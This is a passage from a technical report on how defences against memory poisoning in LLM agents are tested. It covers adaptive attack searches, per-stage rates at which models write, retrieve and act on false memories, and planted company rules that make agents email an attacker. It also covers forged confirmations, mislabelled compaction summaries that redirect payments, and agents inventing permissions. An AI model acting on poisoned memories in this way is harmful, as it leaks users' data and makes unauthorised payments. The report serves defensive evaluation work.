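Surviving a search shows only that a defence withstood a particular attacker for a particular number of attempts. In the 2025 study, the search succeeded in 71% of cases against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, and half of those successes took 110 attempts or fewer. If the researchers had stopped at 110 attempts, they would have reported a success rate of about 36%.

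A suite should report more than the number of attempts, because the work involved in an attempt varies widely. PipePoison needed an average of 4.6 rounds when the shadow system matched the victim's, and up to 27.8 when it did not, with a limit of 50. These counts are far below 800, but when the systems differed, every round ran on three shadow systems, and on each one the software had to write the memory, search for it and answer the query twice. A suite should also state what feedback the attacker received, which model proposed the variants, whether it knew the defence, and whether the search could start again from scratch. In the 2025 study, single runs usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and the researchers expected several separate runs to find more.

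They did not try to measure how much effort it took to break each defence. They think a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors, and that tests should give the attacker generous resources. This is a reasonable standard for claims of robustness, but a firm choosing between two imperfect defences may still want to know that one takes 20 attempts to break and the other 110, especially if the attacker cannot make a good copy of the firm's agent.

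#### Freezing the attacks

The successful attacks from one search can be saved and reused as a fixed test, which takes much less compute than searching again and gives everyone the same attacks. If the saved attacks break a new defence, the failure is real, but if they don't, that is much weaker evidence that the defence works, as with hand-written attacks reused on another defence. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, even a changed version of the same defence calls for an attack that takes the change into account.

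Das and colleagues show how much less effective a saved attack can become when only the model changes. They optimised emails against GPT-5 Mini, then sent the same emails to GPT-5 with no defence in place.

| Memory type | GPT-5 Mini (searched) | GPT-5 (same emails) |
|---|---|---|
| List edited by the agent | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 85% | 0% |
| Stored text chunks | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history only | 60% | 35% |

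The saved emails had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 with Mem0. Das and colleagues expect a new search against GPT-5 to do considerably better, but they did not run one because of the cost. Without that search, the 0% could reflect either a stronger model or emails written for a different one.

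## Measuring what happens on each rung

Suppose an attack gets its content into memory in 90% of cases, the agent retrieves 70% of those memories, and it acts on 60% of the ones it retrieves. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. A second attack gets its content into memory in only 40% of cases, but the agent retrieves 97% of those memories and acts on 98% of the ones it retrieves, so the ASR is also about 38%.

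The two results call for different responses. If the first attacker always wrote to memory successfully, the ASR would rise only to 42%, because the agent often fails to retrieve the memory or ignores it. The same improvement would raise the second attack's ASR to 95%. If a suite reports only the final rate, readers can't see how much a defence depends on one stage.

### Measuring the stages separately

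In May 2026, *Hidden in Memory* reported separate rates for writing, retrieval and use of false memories on six models. The attacker controls a document that the user shows to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The researchers tested writing on 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 500 aimed at changing the assistant's answers or opinions and 200 at changing what it did with tools. To test retrieval and use, they placed 400 of the false memories among harmless ones and started a new session without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory.

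The table covers the memories meant to change the assistant's actions. The model managed its own memory in the writing test, while a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Written | Retrieved for a related request | Used once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
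| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Sonnet 4.6 was by far the safest model, almost entirely because it seldom saved the false memory. Once the memory was in its context window, Sonnet followed it in 60% of cases. A firm using Sonnet would therefore lose most of the protection if it let a program that saved false memories more often write the memories.

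The researchers separated the stages because Sonnet wrote too few false memories to measure the later stages reliably. But this means Sonnet's retrieval and use rates come largely from memories it would not have written. Multiplying the average rates can also mislead if the memories that are easiest to write are harder to retrieve or use. The researchers' own end-to-end rates for these memories ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, so the 79% for GPT-5.4 is too high.

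The rates also depended on the kind of memory. GPT-5.4 wrote 99.4% of the false memories meant to change its answers, but used only 42% of those it retrieved for related requests. When the request was unrelated, retrieval fell to between 3% and 8% across the six models. A suite with only closely related requests therefore measures how bad the attack is when a request is related to the false memory, but overstates how often the attack affects ordinary use.

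*Hidden in Memory* measures every stage but confuses two of them in its introduction, which gives 60% to 89% as the rate at which agents retrieve poisoned memories. The detailed results show that this is the rate at which agents use those memories after retrieving them. The paper also repeated some attacks by hand on public chat products, and Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases (96%). This does not contradict the low rates in the main test, because the repeated attacks were chosen from ones that had already succeeded.

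Stage rates can also explain differences between memory systems. In the MemoryDojo experiment described at the start, Yang and colleagues followed one planted instruction through many later tasks. Dividing their success rates by their retrieval rates shows how often the agent achieved the attacker's aim once the poison was in its context window. This rate is between 23% and 24% for A-MEM, Memora, Letta and Graphiti, although their overall success rates ranged from 7.8% to 21.0%. The model, GPT-5.6-Luna, apparently followed the poison about equally often in all four once it was retrieved, and the systems differed in how often they retrieved it. Mem0 is the exception at 14%, perhaps because its rewriting often left only a fragment of the instruction. The calculation assumes that the attack never succeeded without retrieval.

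#### Poison that is stored but not used

A defence may score badly at one stage by design. SAFE-Mem stores claims from web pages as reports of what the pages said, and restricts their later use. In tests published in October 2026, Li and colleagues, who designed it, found that it stored the poison in 38.0% of cases on GPT-5.6-terra, compared with 21.9% for an undefended memory. The agent then retrieved the poison for 1.1% of the attacked requests, and the end-to-end ASR was 2.6%. If attack success meant getting content into memory, as Dash and colleagues define it, SAFE-Mem would look worse than no defence.

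These figures cannot be multiplied as in the opening example. The undefended agent wrote the poison to memory in 21.9% of cases but retrieved it in 30.2%, which would be impossible if each case had its own memory. Li and colleagues put the content of all 6,240 cases into one store, so an agent could retrieve a similar claim from another case.

### When every write succeeds

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences and found no difference between them at the writing stage. The attacker places false company rules among the documents that the agent can search. In the first session, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks for a project update by email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends the attacker a copy.

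Leong ran the main test in April 2026 on nine open-weight models: six from the Qwen family, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B. Leong ran the attack on each model 40 times without a defence and 40 times with each of the six defences, making 2,520 runs. The agent saved the instruction in every run. The next table gives the ASR for all nine models and for the seven whose results Leong considers reproducible.

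| Defence | ASR, nine models | ASR, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Two filters on the user's message | 88.9% each | 100% |
| Two filters on retrieved documents | 88.9% each | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| No tool for recalling memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The filters on the user's message could not catch the false rules, because the rules arrived in a document. The two filters on retrieved documents examined them but flagged nothing. One was a classifier built from 60 examples and the other a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters. Three larger judges recognised the same content in a separate test, so the result is much stronger evidence against these two filters than against filtering documents in general. The apparent average improvement from the security rules came entirely from one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, whose undefended result Leong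 could not reproduce.

Removing the recall tool worked because the agent could no longer read what it had saved. The poison stayed in memory, though, and some models found the original rules by searching the company documents again. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Mistral Large 3 did this and sent the email in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 22 for GPT-OSS-120B and 13 for GLM-5.

The perfect write rate is weak evidence that writing can't be stopped, because Leong chose models that had already saved the instruction in a preliminary test, and none of the six defences checks a memory when the agent tries to save it. Defences that do, such as the consistency check in MemPoison-Bench, can stop many attacks. Models can also refuse to save the instruction. When Leong tested 29 hosted models in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 never saved it in ten runs, and in eight of them it said it would not.

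### Zeros that come from the test

Leong's tests also produced several attack success rates of zero that had nothing to do with safety. In an early test of 21 hosted models, no agent sent the attacker anything in 210 runs because the malicious documents were missing from the collection. When Leong added them, the attack succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 5 of 10 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 10 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which had looked resistant.

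A software fault had a similar effect. The memory tool mixed up its inputs and saved a label instead of the instruction. The attack succeeded in none of ten runs on GPT-5.1 with the fault present, and in all ten runs after the fault was corrected, on the same day and with the same script.

The wording of the final request also mattered. In the corrected test, the attack failed in all 40 runs on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, although GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's address every time. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 sent no email in any of their 80 runs, so nobody could tell whom they would have copied in. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agents to send the email, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs on GPT-5.4, 6 of 20 on Haiku 4.5 and 5 of 20 on GPT-5.6-sol.

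Counting tool calls can produce the opposite error. GPT-5.6-luna called the save tool in all ten runs, so a tester who counted calls would have recorded ten successful writes, but the saved text never included the attacker's address. To avoid both errors, testers need to read what the memory contains after the first session and confirm that the agent would carry out the legitimate version of the final task. They also need an undefended run in which the attack works, because otherwise they can't tell whether the defence is the reason no attacks succeeded.

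The victim's queries also have to contain the trigger. When Gowda corrected the protocol to include AgentPoison's trigger phrase in those queries, the attack's measured retrieval success rose from 0.25 to 1.00. The lower figure is still useful because it measures retrieval success when the user never types the phrase.

### What a defence costs

Leong's agents completed every harmless task after losing their recall tool. Those tasks took place in a single session and needed no memories, so the perfect score did not measure what the user had lost. Leong acknowledges that nobody measured tasks that need recall. Removing the accounting agent's recall tool would prevent the false payment, but it would also stop the agent from looking up a genuine account number it had saved last month.

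In July 2026, Gao and colleagues showed how rejecting legitimate updates hurts an agent's accuracy, using a control that rejects every new memory, true or false. They removed a necessary fact from the agent's starting memory and supplied it again as a legitimate update. The control blocked every attack, but the agent answered correctly only 2.2% of the time when it needed the update. The standard clean runs contain no such updates, and the consistency check admits the starting memories unexamined, so the check could reject every genuine update without lowering its score on those runs.

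The control also shows that the measured attack success rate may not reach zero, for reasons unrelated to the defence. With no poison in memory, 3.7% of answers matched the attacker's target because of guesses or scoring errors. The consistency check's 4.8% against single harmful records is close to that level, although the two tests used different tasks. Li and colleagues ran a similar control for MPBench with an empty memory and found a rate of 0.2% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on GPT-5.6-terra.

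#### Two results for TMA-NM

In June 2026, Louck reported in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that TMA-NM, which ties a memory's authority to the channel it arrived on, allowed 100% of legitimate actions. Four months later, Li and colleagues reported that an agent using TMA-NM recalled only 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had asked it to remember. The two figures are for different tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

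The 100% that Louck reports covers only consequential actions, such as payments and settings changes, that trusted sources had confirmed. TMA-NM allowed the same confirmed actions as an agent with no defence.

Li and colleagues used 249 cases in which a user explicitly asked the agent to remember something, and checked whether a later answer contained it. In most of these cases, the request came with a document or other outside content. They ran Louck's monitor under a strict reading, which withheld every memory derived from outside content, even from ordinary answers. Louck's design lets the agent use such memories in ordinary answers, with their source attached. Li and colleagues also tried a looser reading that restricted only security-relevant values. The results below are for Qwen3.8-Flash. Restraint measures how often the agent later avoided stating as fact something that a document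 had merely suggested about the user.

| Defence | ASR | Requested memories recalled | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 78.3% | 35.5% |
| TMA-NM, strict reading | 1.4% | 2.0% | 98.7% |
| TMA-NM, looser reading | 35.3% | 76.3% | 37.1% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.9% | 83.1% | 49.2% |

The looser reading restored nearly all of the lost memories but stopped few attacks. The results show that TMA-NM cannot easily keep false claims out of answers, because to do so it had to discard most of what users wanted to keep. They do not refute Louck's claim that it blocks every harmful action, since the ASR here also includes misleading answers, which TMA-NM was never meant to prevent.

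The strict reading shows high restraint, but an agent that remembers almost nothing also repeats few false claims. High restraint and a low ASR are therefore evidence of a good defence only if the agent can still recall what it should.

Li and colleagues designed SAFE-Mem, a competing defence, and a test built around requests to remember something favours a defence with a special rule for such requests. Louck's choice of tasks suited TMA-NM in the same way. Another test by Li and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it uses an existing health-records agent and measures how many of the memories retrieved for harmless questions each defence removes. On GPT-4o-mini, TMA-NM removed 70.4% and SAFE-Mem 2.0%. Giving every user a separate memory removed 71.4%, so TMA-NM removed about as many of these memories from the shared store as not sharing it at all.

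### Full memories and ordinary traffic

Sunil and colleagues found that MINJA works much less well on a memory that already holds relevant legitimate records than on the almost empty ones in its original tests. This is because legitimate records can take the place of poisoned ones at retrieval. If an agent retrieves three records and only the attacker's five are relevant, all three are poisoned. If 15 legitimate records are equally relevant and the agent in effect draws three of the 20 at random, the chance that all three are poisoned falls below 1%, and the chance that at least one is poisoned is 60%.

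How much protection this gives depends on how the agent handles a mixture of poisoned and legitimate records. One poisoned record was often enough in Sharma's tests, while an agent that does what most of its examples do would usually be safe. The mixture also changes over time. A new employee's assistant, or an accounting agent handling its first invoice from a supplier, has few legitimate records to offset the poisoned ones. A suite should therefore test both an empty memory and a full one, and state how many relevant legitimate records the full one holds.

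Tests of detectors have a related problem, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of poisoned memories than real stores do. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned memories and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a store of 10,000 memories, ten of them poisoned, it raises about 500 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Only about 2% of its alarms are then correct, and an administrator would probably stop reading them.

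This does not show up in some common measures of accuracy. *Hidden in Memory* also describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity while it reads a document. They reached an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is the same whether half of the documents are poisoned or one in a thousand, and it does not measure how many false alarms a user would see at a given detection threshold.

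Ordinary traffic can also differ from the examples used to set up a detector. Gao and colleagues set their filters' thresholds on separate clean records, aiming to keep 85% of them. In the main test described earlier, the perplexity filter reduced correct answers by more than that target would suggest, probably because language models rate configuration values and web addresses as unusual text.

The mismatch can also make a detector too lenient. Leong's document classifier was correct on all 12 held-out test examples, but it removed none of the malicious documents in 360 attack runs. The perfect test score is weak evidence even for similar examples, since a classifier with a true accuracy of about 80% would get all 12 right 7% of the time.

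### How much a zero proves

TMA-NM's main result was zero successes in 192 trials for each kind of attack. A defence with a small but real failure rate could produce the same result by luck. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Louck used the 95% Wilson interval, whose upper limit after zero successes in n independent trials is

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84),

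where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The limit is 28% for ten trials, 9% for 40 and 2.0% for 192.

A 2% success rate is low for one attempt but not for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the risk of at least one success is about 87%. Showing that the risk over 100 attempts is at most 5% requires an upper limit of about 0.05% for a single attempt, which takes nearly 7,500 independent trials without a success. In a different study by Louck, TMA-NM also had no successes in 4,032 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 0.1% per attempt, or roughly 9% over 100 attempts.

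Real attempts are seldom independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If a fixed rule blocks a message once, it will block the same message all 100 times. But a 2% average might also mean that one kind of request in 50 always gets through, so an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. A searching attacker also learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. The 87% figure therefore illustrates how small risks add up, but doesn't predict the outcome for a particular firm.

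#### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The interval also assumes that the test's trials are independent. Louck ran 24 cases on each of eight models, for 192 trials in total. If all eight models received the same 24 cases, only 24 different situations could have exposed a gap in TMA-NM's rules, and 24 trials would give an upper limit of 14%. Changing the model helps show whether different agents attempt the action, but it adds little information about a rule that depends only on labels.

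Leong's 40 runs per condition were closer to copies than to independent trials, because the models ran with a setting that makes their output nearly the same each time. Nearly every condition therefore had either no successes or 40. Without the recall tool, the attack on Qwen-3-32B succeeded in 0 of 40 runs in April 2026, and the interval for the success rate had an upper limit of 9%. In June, the attack succeeded in all 40 runs against the same model and defence, and in a later repeat it succeeded in 0 of 7. The narrow interval described how stable the result was on one installation and did not account for a change in conditions that Leong could not identify.

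Pooling runs across models can make a result look more precise than it is. Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 40 of 360 runs without the recall tool, with a published interval of 8.3% to 14.8%. All 40 successes came from one model. If each model counts as a single observation, the attack succeeded on one of nine, and the interval runs from about 2% to 43%. Even that may be too narrow for models in general, since six of the nine belong to one family and Leong had picked them for being vulnerable.

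Variants of one scenario raise the same difficulty in larger benchmarks. Gao and colleagues wrote 100 basic scenarios and expanded them into 900 combinations of level and channel, each with many differently worded cases. Cases from the same combination share a correct answer and a false one, and differ only in wording and minor details. A defence that recognises one false address may catch every variant that uses it. Gao and colleagues therefore limited the number of variants from each combination and labelled every case with its origin. Other researchers can use these labels to calculate intervals by resampling whole groups of related cases.

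Li and colleagues did something similar for MPBench by resampling distinct requests, which changed the limits of their intervals by at most 0.1 percentage points. The 2,999 scored attacks included 2,893 distinct requests, so there was little repetition to correct. But all the cases shared one memory, so a poisoned claim from one case could determine the result of another. Resampling the requests leaves that memory unchanged. Estimating this source of error would require rebuilding the memory several times with different cases and rerunning the whole test each time.

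Their intervals also don't account for scoring errors. A language model judged whether each answer acted on the poison, and it agreed with the researchers on 83.5% of 200 answers. In 27 of the 33 disagreements, it reported a successful attack where they saw none. At that error rate, the gap between SAFE-Mem's 2.6% and TMA-NM's 2.7% on GPT-5.6-terra is too small to be meaningful, and either figure could include scoring errors.

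## What a graded suite can and cannot show about robustness

A developer whose defence has passed every rung of a graded suite will want to call it robust. The test results support that conclusion only together with four premises:

1. Later rungs are harder to withstand than earlier ones.
2. The rungs cover the ways an attacker could approach the defence.
3. The attack on the top rung is close to the best possible attack.
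4. The test resembles the system in which the defence will run.

### The order of the rungs

One study in Louck's benchmark MEM-INV-Bench, from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026), tests three versions of each attack. The static version is blatant. The version labelled adaptive disguises its purpose, but Louck did not adjust it to each defence. In the white-box version, the attacker knows Louck's own defence, TMA-NM, and adds false claims that trusted parties have confirmed the planted value. The study used the same eight models as the laundering comparison above, with 1,344 runs for each figure below. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

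| Defence | Static | Adaptive (disguised) | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Lineage | 24.4% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Content detector | 6.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
| TMA-NM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Success rates rise from left to right only for the content detector. They fall for the undefended agent and for lineage, so a higher rung is not always a stronger attack. The white-box attack was the easiest of the three for lineage to stop and the hardest for the detector because it was written against a different defence, TMA-NM, which requires trusted sources to confirm a value. The attack supplies false confirmations to satisfy that rule. Lineage does not rely on such claims, but the detector is a language model that checks the text of each memory for malice, so a reassuring statement can lead it to accept a poisoned memory.

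The detector's decline is steeper than its raw failure rates indicate, because the attacks themselves became weaker. Compared with the undefended agent, it let through about 15% as many static attacks but 58% as many white-box attacks. The average includes GPT-5-chat, on which the detector flagged nothing and which accounts for nearly all of its static failures. On the other seven models, it let through about 0.1% of static attacks, 9% of disguised ones and 12% of white-box ones.

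The white-box attack was not a hard test of TMA-NM either. TMA-NM counts confirmations by their recorded source, so a claim of approval inside an untrusted memory has no weight, however official it sounds. A better-informed attacker would have targeted the way the monitor worked out which memory had supplied a value. In this study, the monitor did this by comparing text. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade that comparison by obscuring the value, but none of the three versions tried this.

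In July 2026, Spencer ran the six attacks graded by plausibility and again found that failures did not follow the order of the rungs. A memory that stored claims as plain facts failed on three of the middle rungs: a subscription notice, an invoice and a message impersonating a contact. It withstood the implausible attacks at the bottom and the open attempt at memory poisoning at the top, so a tester who ran only the top rung would have missed all three failures.

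A suite designer can reply that the rungs should rank attackers, not attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can still send the blatant message, so extra knowledge never makes an attacker weaker. If each rung's score were the best result among all the attacks available to that attacker, the success rate could not fall from one rung to the next. In Louck's study, this method puts the white-box attacker's success rate against lineage at 24.4% or more, not zero. Against the detector, the rate is at least 12.9%, or about 17% if the attacker also knows which model the agent uses and picks the version that works best on it.

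This restores the order, but it shows that the white-box rung added nothing to the test of lineage. A new rung makes a test harder only if its attacks use the attacker's new knowledge against the defence being tested.

### What the rungs leave out

Attacks from other researchers can reveal gaps in a suite. Louck reproduced four published attacks on the same eight models. Two, MemMorph and the data-stealing Trojan Hippo, appeared earlier in this report. The other two are MemoryGraft, which plants false records of successful tasks, and a conversational Trojan, which uses ordinary dialogue to plant a memory that a later trigger activates.

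| Defence | Trojan Hippo | MemoryGraft | MemMorph | Conversational Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 41% | 27% | 7% |
| Content detector | 44% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Lineage | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lineage defence stopped every white-box attack in Louck's own set but gave no protection against Trojan Hippo. In this study, the defence also checked proposed values against a trusted registry, and Louck credits that check with stopping the white-box attacks. The check did not flag the attacker's address in Trojan Hippo because the address contradicts nothing in the registry. Testing only with Louck's own set would have missed this weakness, because the attack success rate on its white-box rung was 0%.

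TMA-NM blocked all 1,152 attempts, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as it did without a defence. This is stronger evidence than success against Louck's own attacks, because other people devised these four attacks without trying to make TMA-NM look good. But Louck rebuilt them as fixed scenarios, leaving out the adaptive search. Das and colleagues had searched for a new email for each defence they tested, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) also generates its attacks in an adaptive loop.

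All four attacks also enter through a channel that TMA-NM's monitor correctly labels as untrusted, and the same rule then blocks them. They are therefore closer to four repetitions of one test than to four different tests. The conversational Trojan adds especially little evidence because it seldom worked even without a defence.

*BMA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents, gives some support to TMA-NM's general approach, although it does not test Louck's implementation. Its attack starts from the action the attacker wants, works back to a memory that would cause it, and makes one limited edit to low-trust evidence that the agent may turn into that memory. The study found that enforcing the source's authority when the agent dispatches an action substantially reduced the risk.

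Other attacks get past a defence because none of its checks covers them. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested their own defence for stored conversation history. The defence checks separately for altered history, false source records and hostile instructions. They spread a false claim over several fragments that each looked harmless, and the checks flagged nothing in 80 sessions. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the false claim in 19.5% of turns with three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM-4.5-Air accepted it in 17.7% with six. Separate rungs for history, sources and instructions would not have revealed this weakness, even if the defence had passed each one perfectly.

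The best reply on behalf of a rule-based defence is that the suite doesn't have to list every possible attack. If the rule ignores wording, the suite has to cover the ways the rule's assumptions could fail, not different wordings. For TMA-NM, these failures include a wrong channel label, a value the monitor fails to trace, trusted sources that are not independent, and a compromised channel for user approvals.

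Louck tested the independence of sources in this way on three models. When the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, the attack succeeded 67% of the time. When both sources belonged to the same provider, TMA-NM counted them as one and blocked every attack. Requiring a third source also stopped an attacker who controlled two. We would learn more about TMA-NM from similar tests of wrong labels and obscured values than from further attacks that its rule already covers, though these tests still would not cover an assumption the designer had not noticed.

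### A lower bound on the best attack

For a given defence, let p(a) be the true success rate of attack a. Robustness against a given type of attacker depends on the highest success rate among all the attacks available to that attacker:

p* = the highest value of p(a) over all allowed attacks.

A suite tests only some of them, a₁ to aₙ, so

the highest of p(a₁), …, p(aₙ) ≤ p*.

Apart from sampling error, the highest attack success rate that testers find is therefore a lower bound on p*, the rate the best attacker achieves. Adding attacks can raise this bound or leave it unchanged, but testers cannot tell from the results how far below p* it lies.

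A graded suite can disprove a claim of robustness but cannot prove it. Suppose a developer claims that no attack within the attacker's stated powers works more than 5% of the time. One such attack that reliably works 30% of the time refutes the claim, provided that the successes are not scoring errors. Even a thousand failed attacks would leave the claim unproven, because an untried attack may exceed that rate.

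When testers take the highest of several measured success rates, sampling error can push it above the true maximum. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and testers try each one 20 times, there is a 76% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 20% or more. Testers should therefore repeat the highest-scoring attack on new cases before reporting its rate. A small test can also miss a real weakness. Zero failures on Spencer's 14 distinct probes, for example, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%.

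The gap between the bound and p* can be large even without a sophisticated attacker. Giovanny and colleagues tested two gates meant to stop hostile instructions. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite never accepted a false claim that came as an explicit command. They then reworded the attack to present the claim as an accepted fact. The model accepted it in 49.5% of turns with one gate and 47.7% with the other, so the rewording raised the bound from zero to about the undefended rate of 48.6%. This test was exploratory and used 20 sessions for each condition.

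One response is to search harder for attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed how much this can raise a published success rate. If several teams with no stake in a defence ran large searches and kept reaching the same low maximum, p* would probably be close to it. People trust widely used ciphers partly because decades of attempts have failed to break them. Memory defences have no such record yet. TMA-NM dates from June 2026, and the white-box attack against it used one idea, chosen by its designer.

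### From the test to the deployed agent

In most of Louck's tests, the agent proposed a single action. A more realistic test let it look up information over several turns, one tool call at a time. Across the eight models, the undefended agent fetched the poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 episodes, while TMA-NM blocked every attack. This result and the earlier test on Mem0 make it less likely that the defence works only in a simplified setting, but tests with full memories and ordinary traffic are still needed.

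Deployed agents can also fail without an attacker, and an attack suite does not measure those failures. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks in which permissions changed over time. They tested seven language models that wrote the agent's memory. Without any attack, these models created a false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, the two models that carried out the tasks acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

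In the accounting example, a manager might approve one payment to a new account, and the agent might record that she had approved all future payments to it. That note would be based only on statements from a trusted user, so a defence that only keeps out content from less trusted sources would not prevent the mistake. Even a perfect result against memory poisoning would not show whether the agent makes mistakes of this kind.

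If a firm can run the suite on its own model, memory software and tools, it does not need a published test that resembles its system. Running the suite this way is probably the best solution, because results vary so much between systems. In Louck's study, static attacks on undefended agents had success rates ranging from 10% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever it changed a component, and it still could not reproduce every future conversation.

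### What a proof adds

Testing examines particular attacks, while a proof can cover every attack that a mathematical model allows. Louck described the memory system in a formal language and used a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. The paper states three theorems:

- A defence is unsafe if it judges a memory by its content, or by a link to its source that rewriting can break. The checker found a path in which the agent stores untrusted content, rewrites it and then acts on it.
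- If the monitor does not fix a memory's source when the agent writes it, the system can reach an unsafe state.
- If the monitor does fix the source, and untrusted content gains authority only through independent trusted sources or a new user approval, the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two independent sources. The checker covered all 3,270 reachable states. To address larger systems, Louck defined a set of safety conditions and used the checker to confirm that no single step could take the system from a state that met them to one that did not. Louck then argued by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference. There is still no fully machine-checked proof that covers systems of all sizes.

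The theorem about content and lineage is too strong as worded, because a gate that refuses every action is safe whatever it reads. This happened in Louck's tests, where a content judge stopped all laundering attacks at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. The theorem should also require that the gate allows some useful work.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026) proves a related result that includes this trade-off. It concerns any defence that sees only text, with no record of who wrote it:

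P(accepts a genuine record) − P(accepts a forged record) ≤ d.

Here d is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they can always be distinguished. If d is 0.2, a defence that accepts 90% of genuine notices about a change of bank must accept at least 70% of forged ones. If d is 0, so that the forgeries are perfect imitations, it must accept 90% of them. Testing could not establish this limit, because it also applies to filters that nobody has written yet.

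In the model, the rule that permits an action is almost the same as the definition of a safe action, so the theorem that TMA-NM is safe is less surprising than a check of 3,270 states might make it seem. The checker does confirm that no sequence of writing, rewriting and confirming gets around the rule. Whether the result applies to a real agent depends mainly on the theorem's assumptions, especially that the monitor always records the correct channel.

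#### Correct labels in practice

Current products show how this assumption could fail. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* examined 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the software inserted a model-written summary into the conversation as a user message. Claude Code also lets the agent edit a project file, which is loaded as a user message in the next session. A monitor that relied on these message roles would treat the agent's words, and any hostile content they repeated, as the user's own.

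The study also tested whether such a mistake could lead to a payment to the wrong account. The user stated a landlord's account number, and a hostile notice gave a different one. After compaction, a program derived the permitted payments from the summary. It allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when GPT-5.5 derived the permissions. The program never allowed that payment when it read only the user's own messages.

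These products do not use TMA-NM. A careful developer would label the summary as the agent's work, and on 15 October 2026 OpenAI made that change to the component that reviews Codex's actions. Louck's theorem assumes that labels are correct, so it cannot establish whether a developer has labelled the summary this way.

Correct labels may not be enough either. An attacker who can write to a file the agent reads back might insert an old, genuine message from the user. In a test of this attack on 76 transcripts, a check that verified only the author admitted the repeated message every time. The study's defence, which also checks that the messages are complete and in order, refused it. An attacker could not reuse TMA-NM's approvals, because each works only once. However, an old message with an account number the user has since changed might still pass as trusted information. Louck's threat model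 does not cover such a replay.

#### Where testing goes further

A test can examine what happens when a proof's assumption fails. Giovanny and colleagues proved that their check for altered history detects every change, as long as the attacker cannot also alter the stored fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full text and used for comparison. The check caught all 126 altered histories on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini. When the attacker also replaced the fingerprint, the check missed all 20 altered histories. The proof was correct in both cases, but a firm would have to inspect or test its own system to learn whether an attacker could alter the fingerprint.

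Testing also measures effects that the proof leaves out, such as added delay. Giovanny and colleagues had set a limit of 5% on this delay but measured a median of 11.6% on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and 13.8% on GLM-4.5-Air. Calculating the fingerprint takes microseconds, so most of the delay probably came from elsewhere, such as variation in the hosted models' response times.

The two methods work best together. *PerMIT*, for example, combines machine-checked theorems with the live tests described earlier. The theorems cover untried attacks, and the live tests can show whether the software follows the rule the theorems describe.

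### What suites do support

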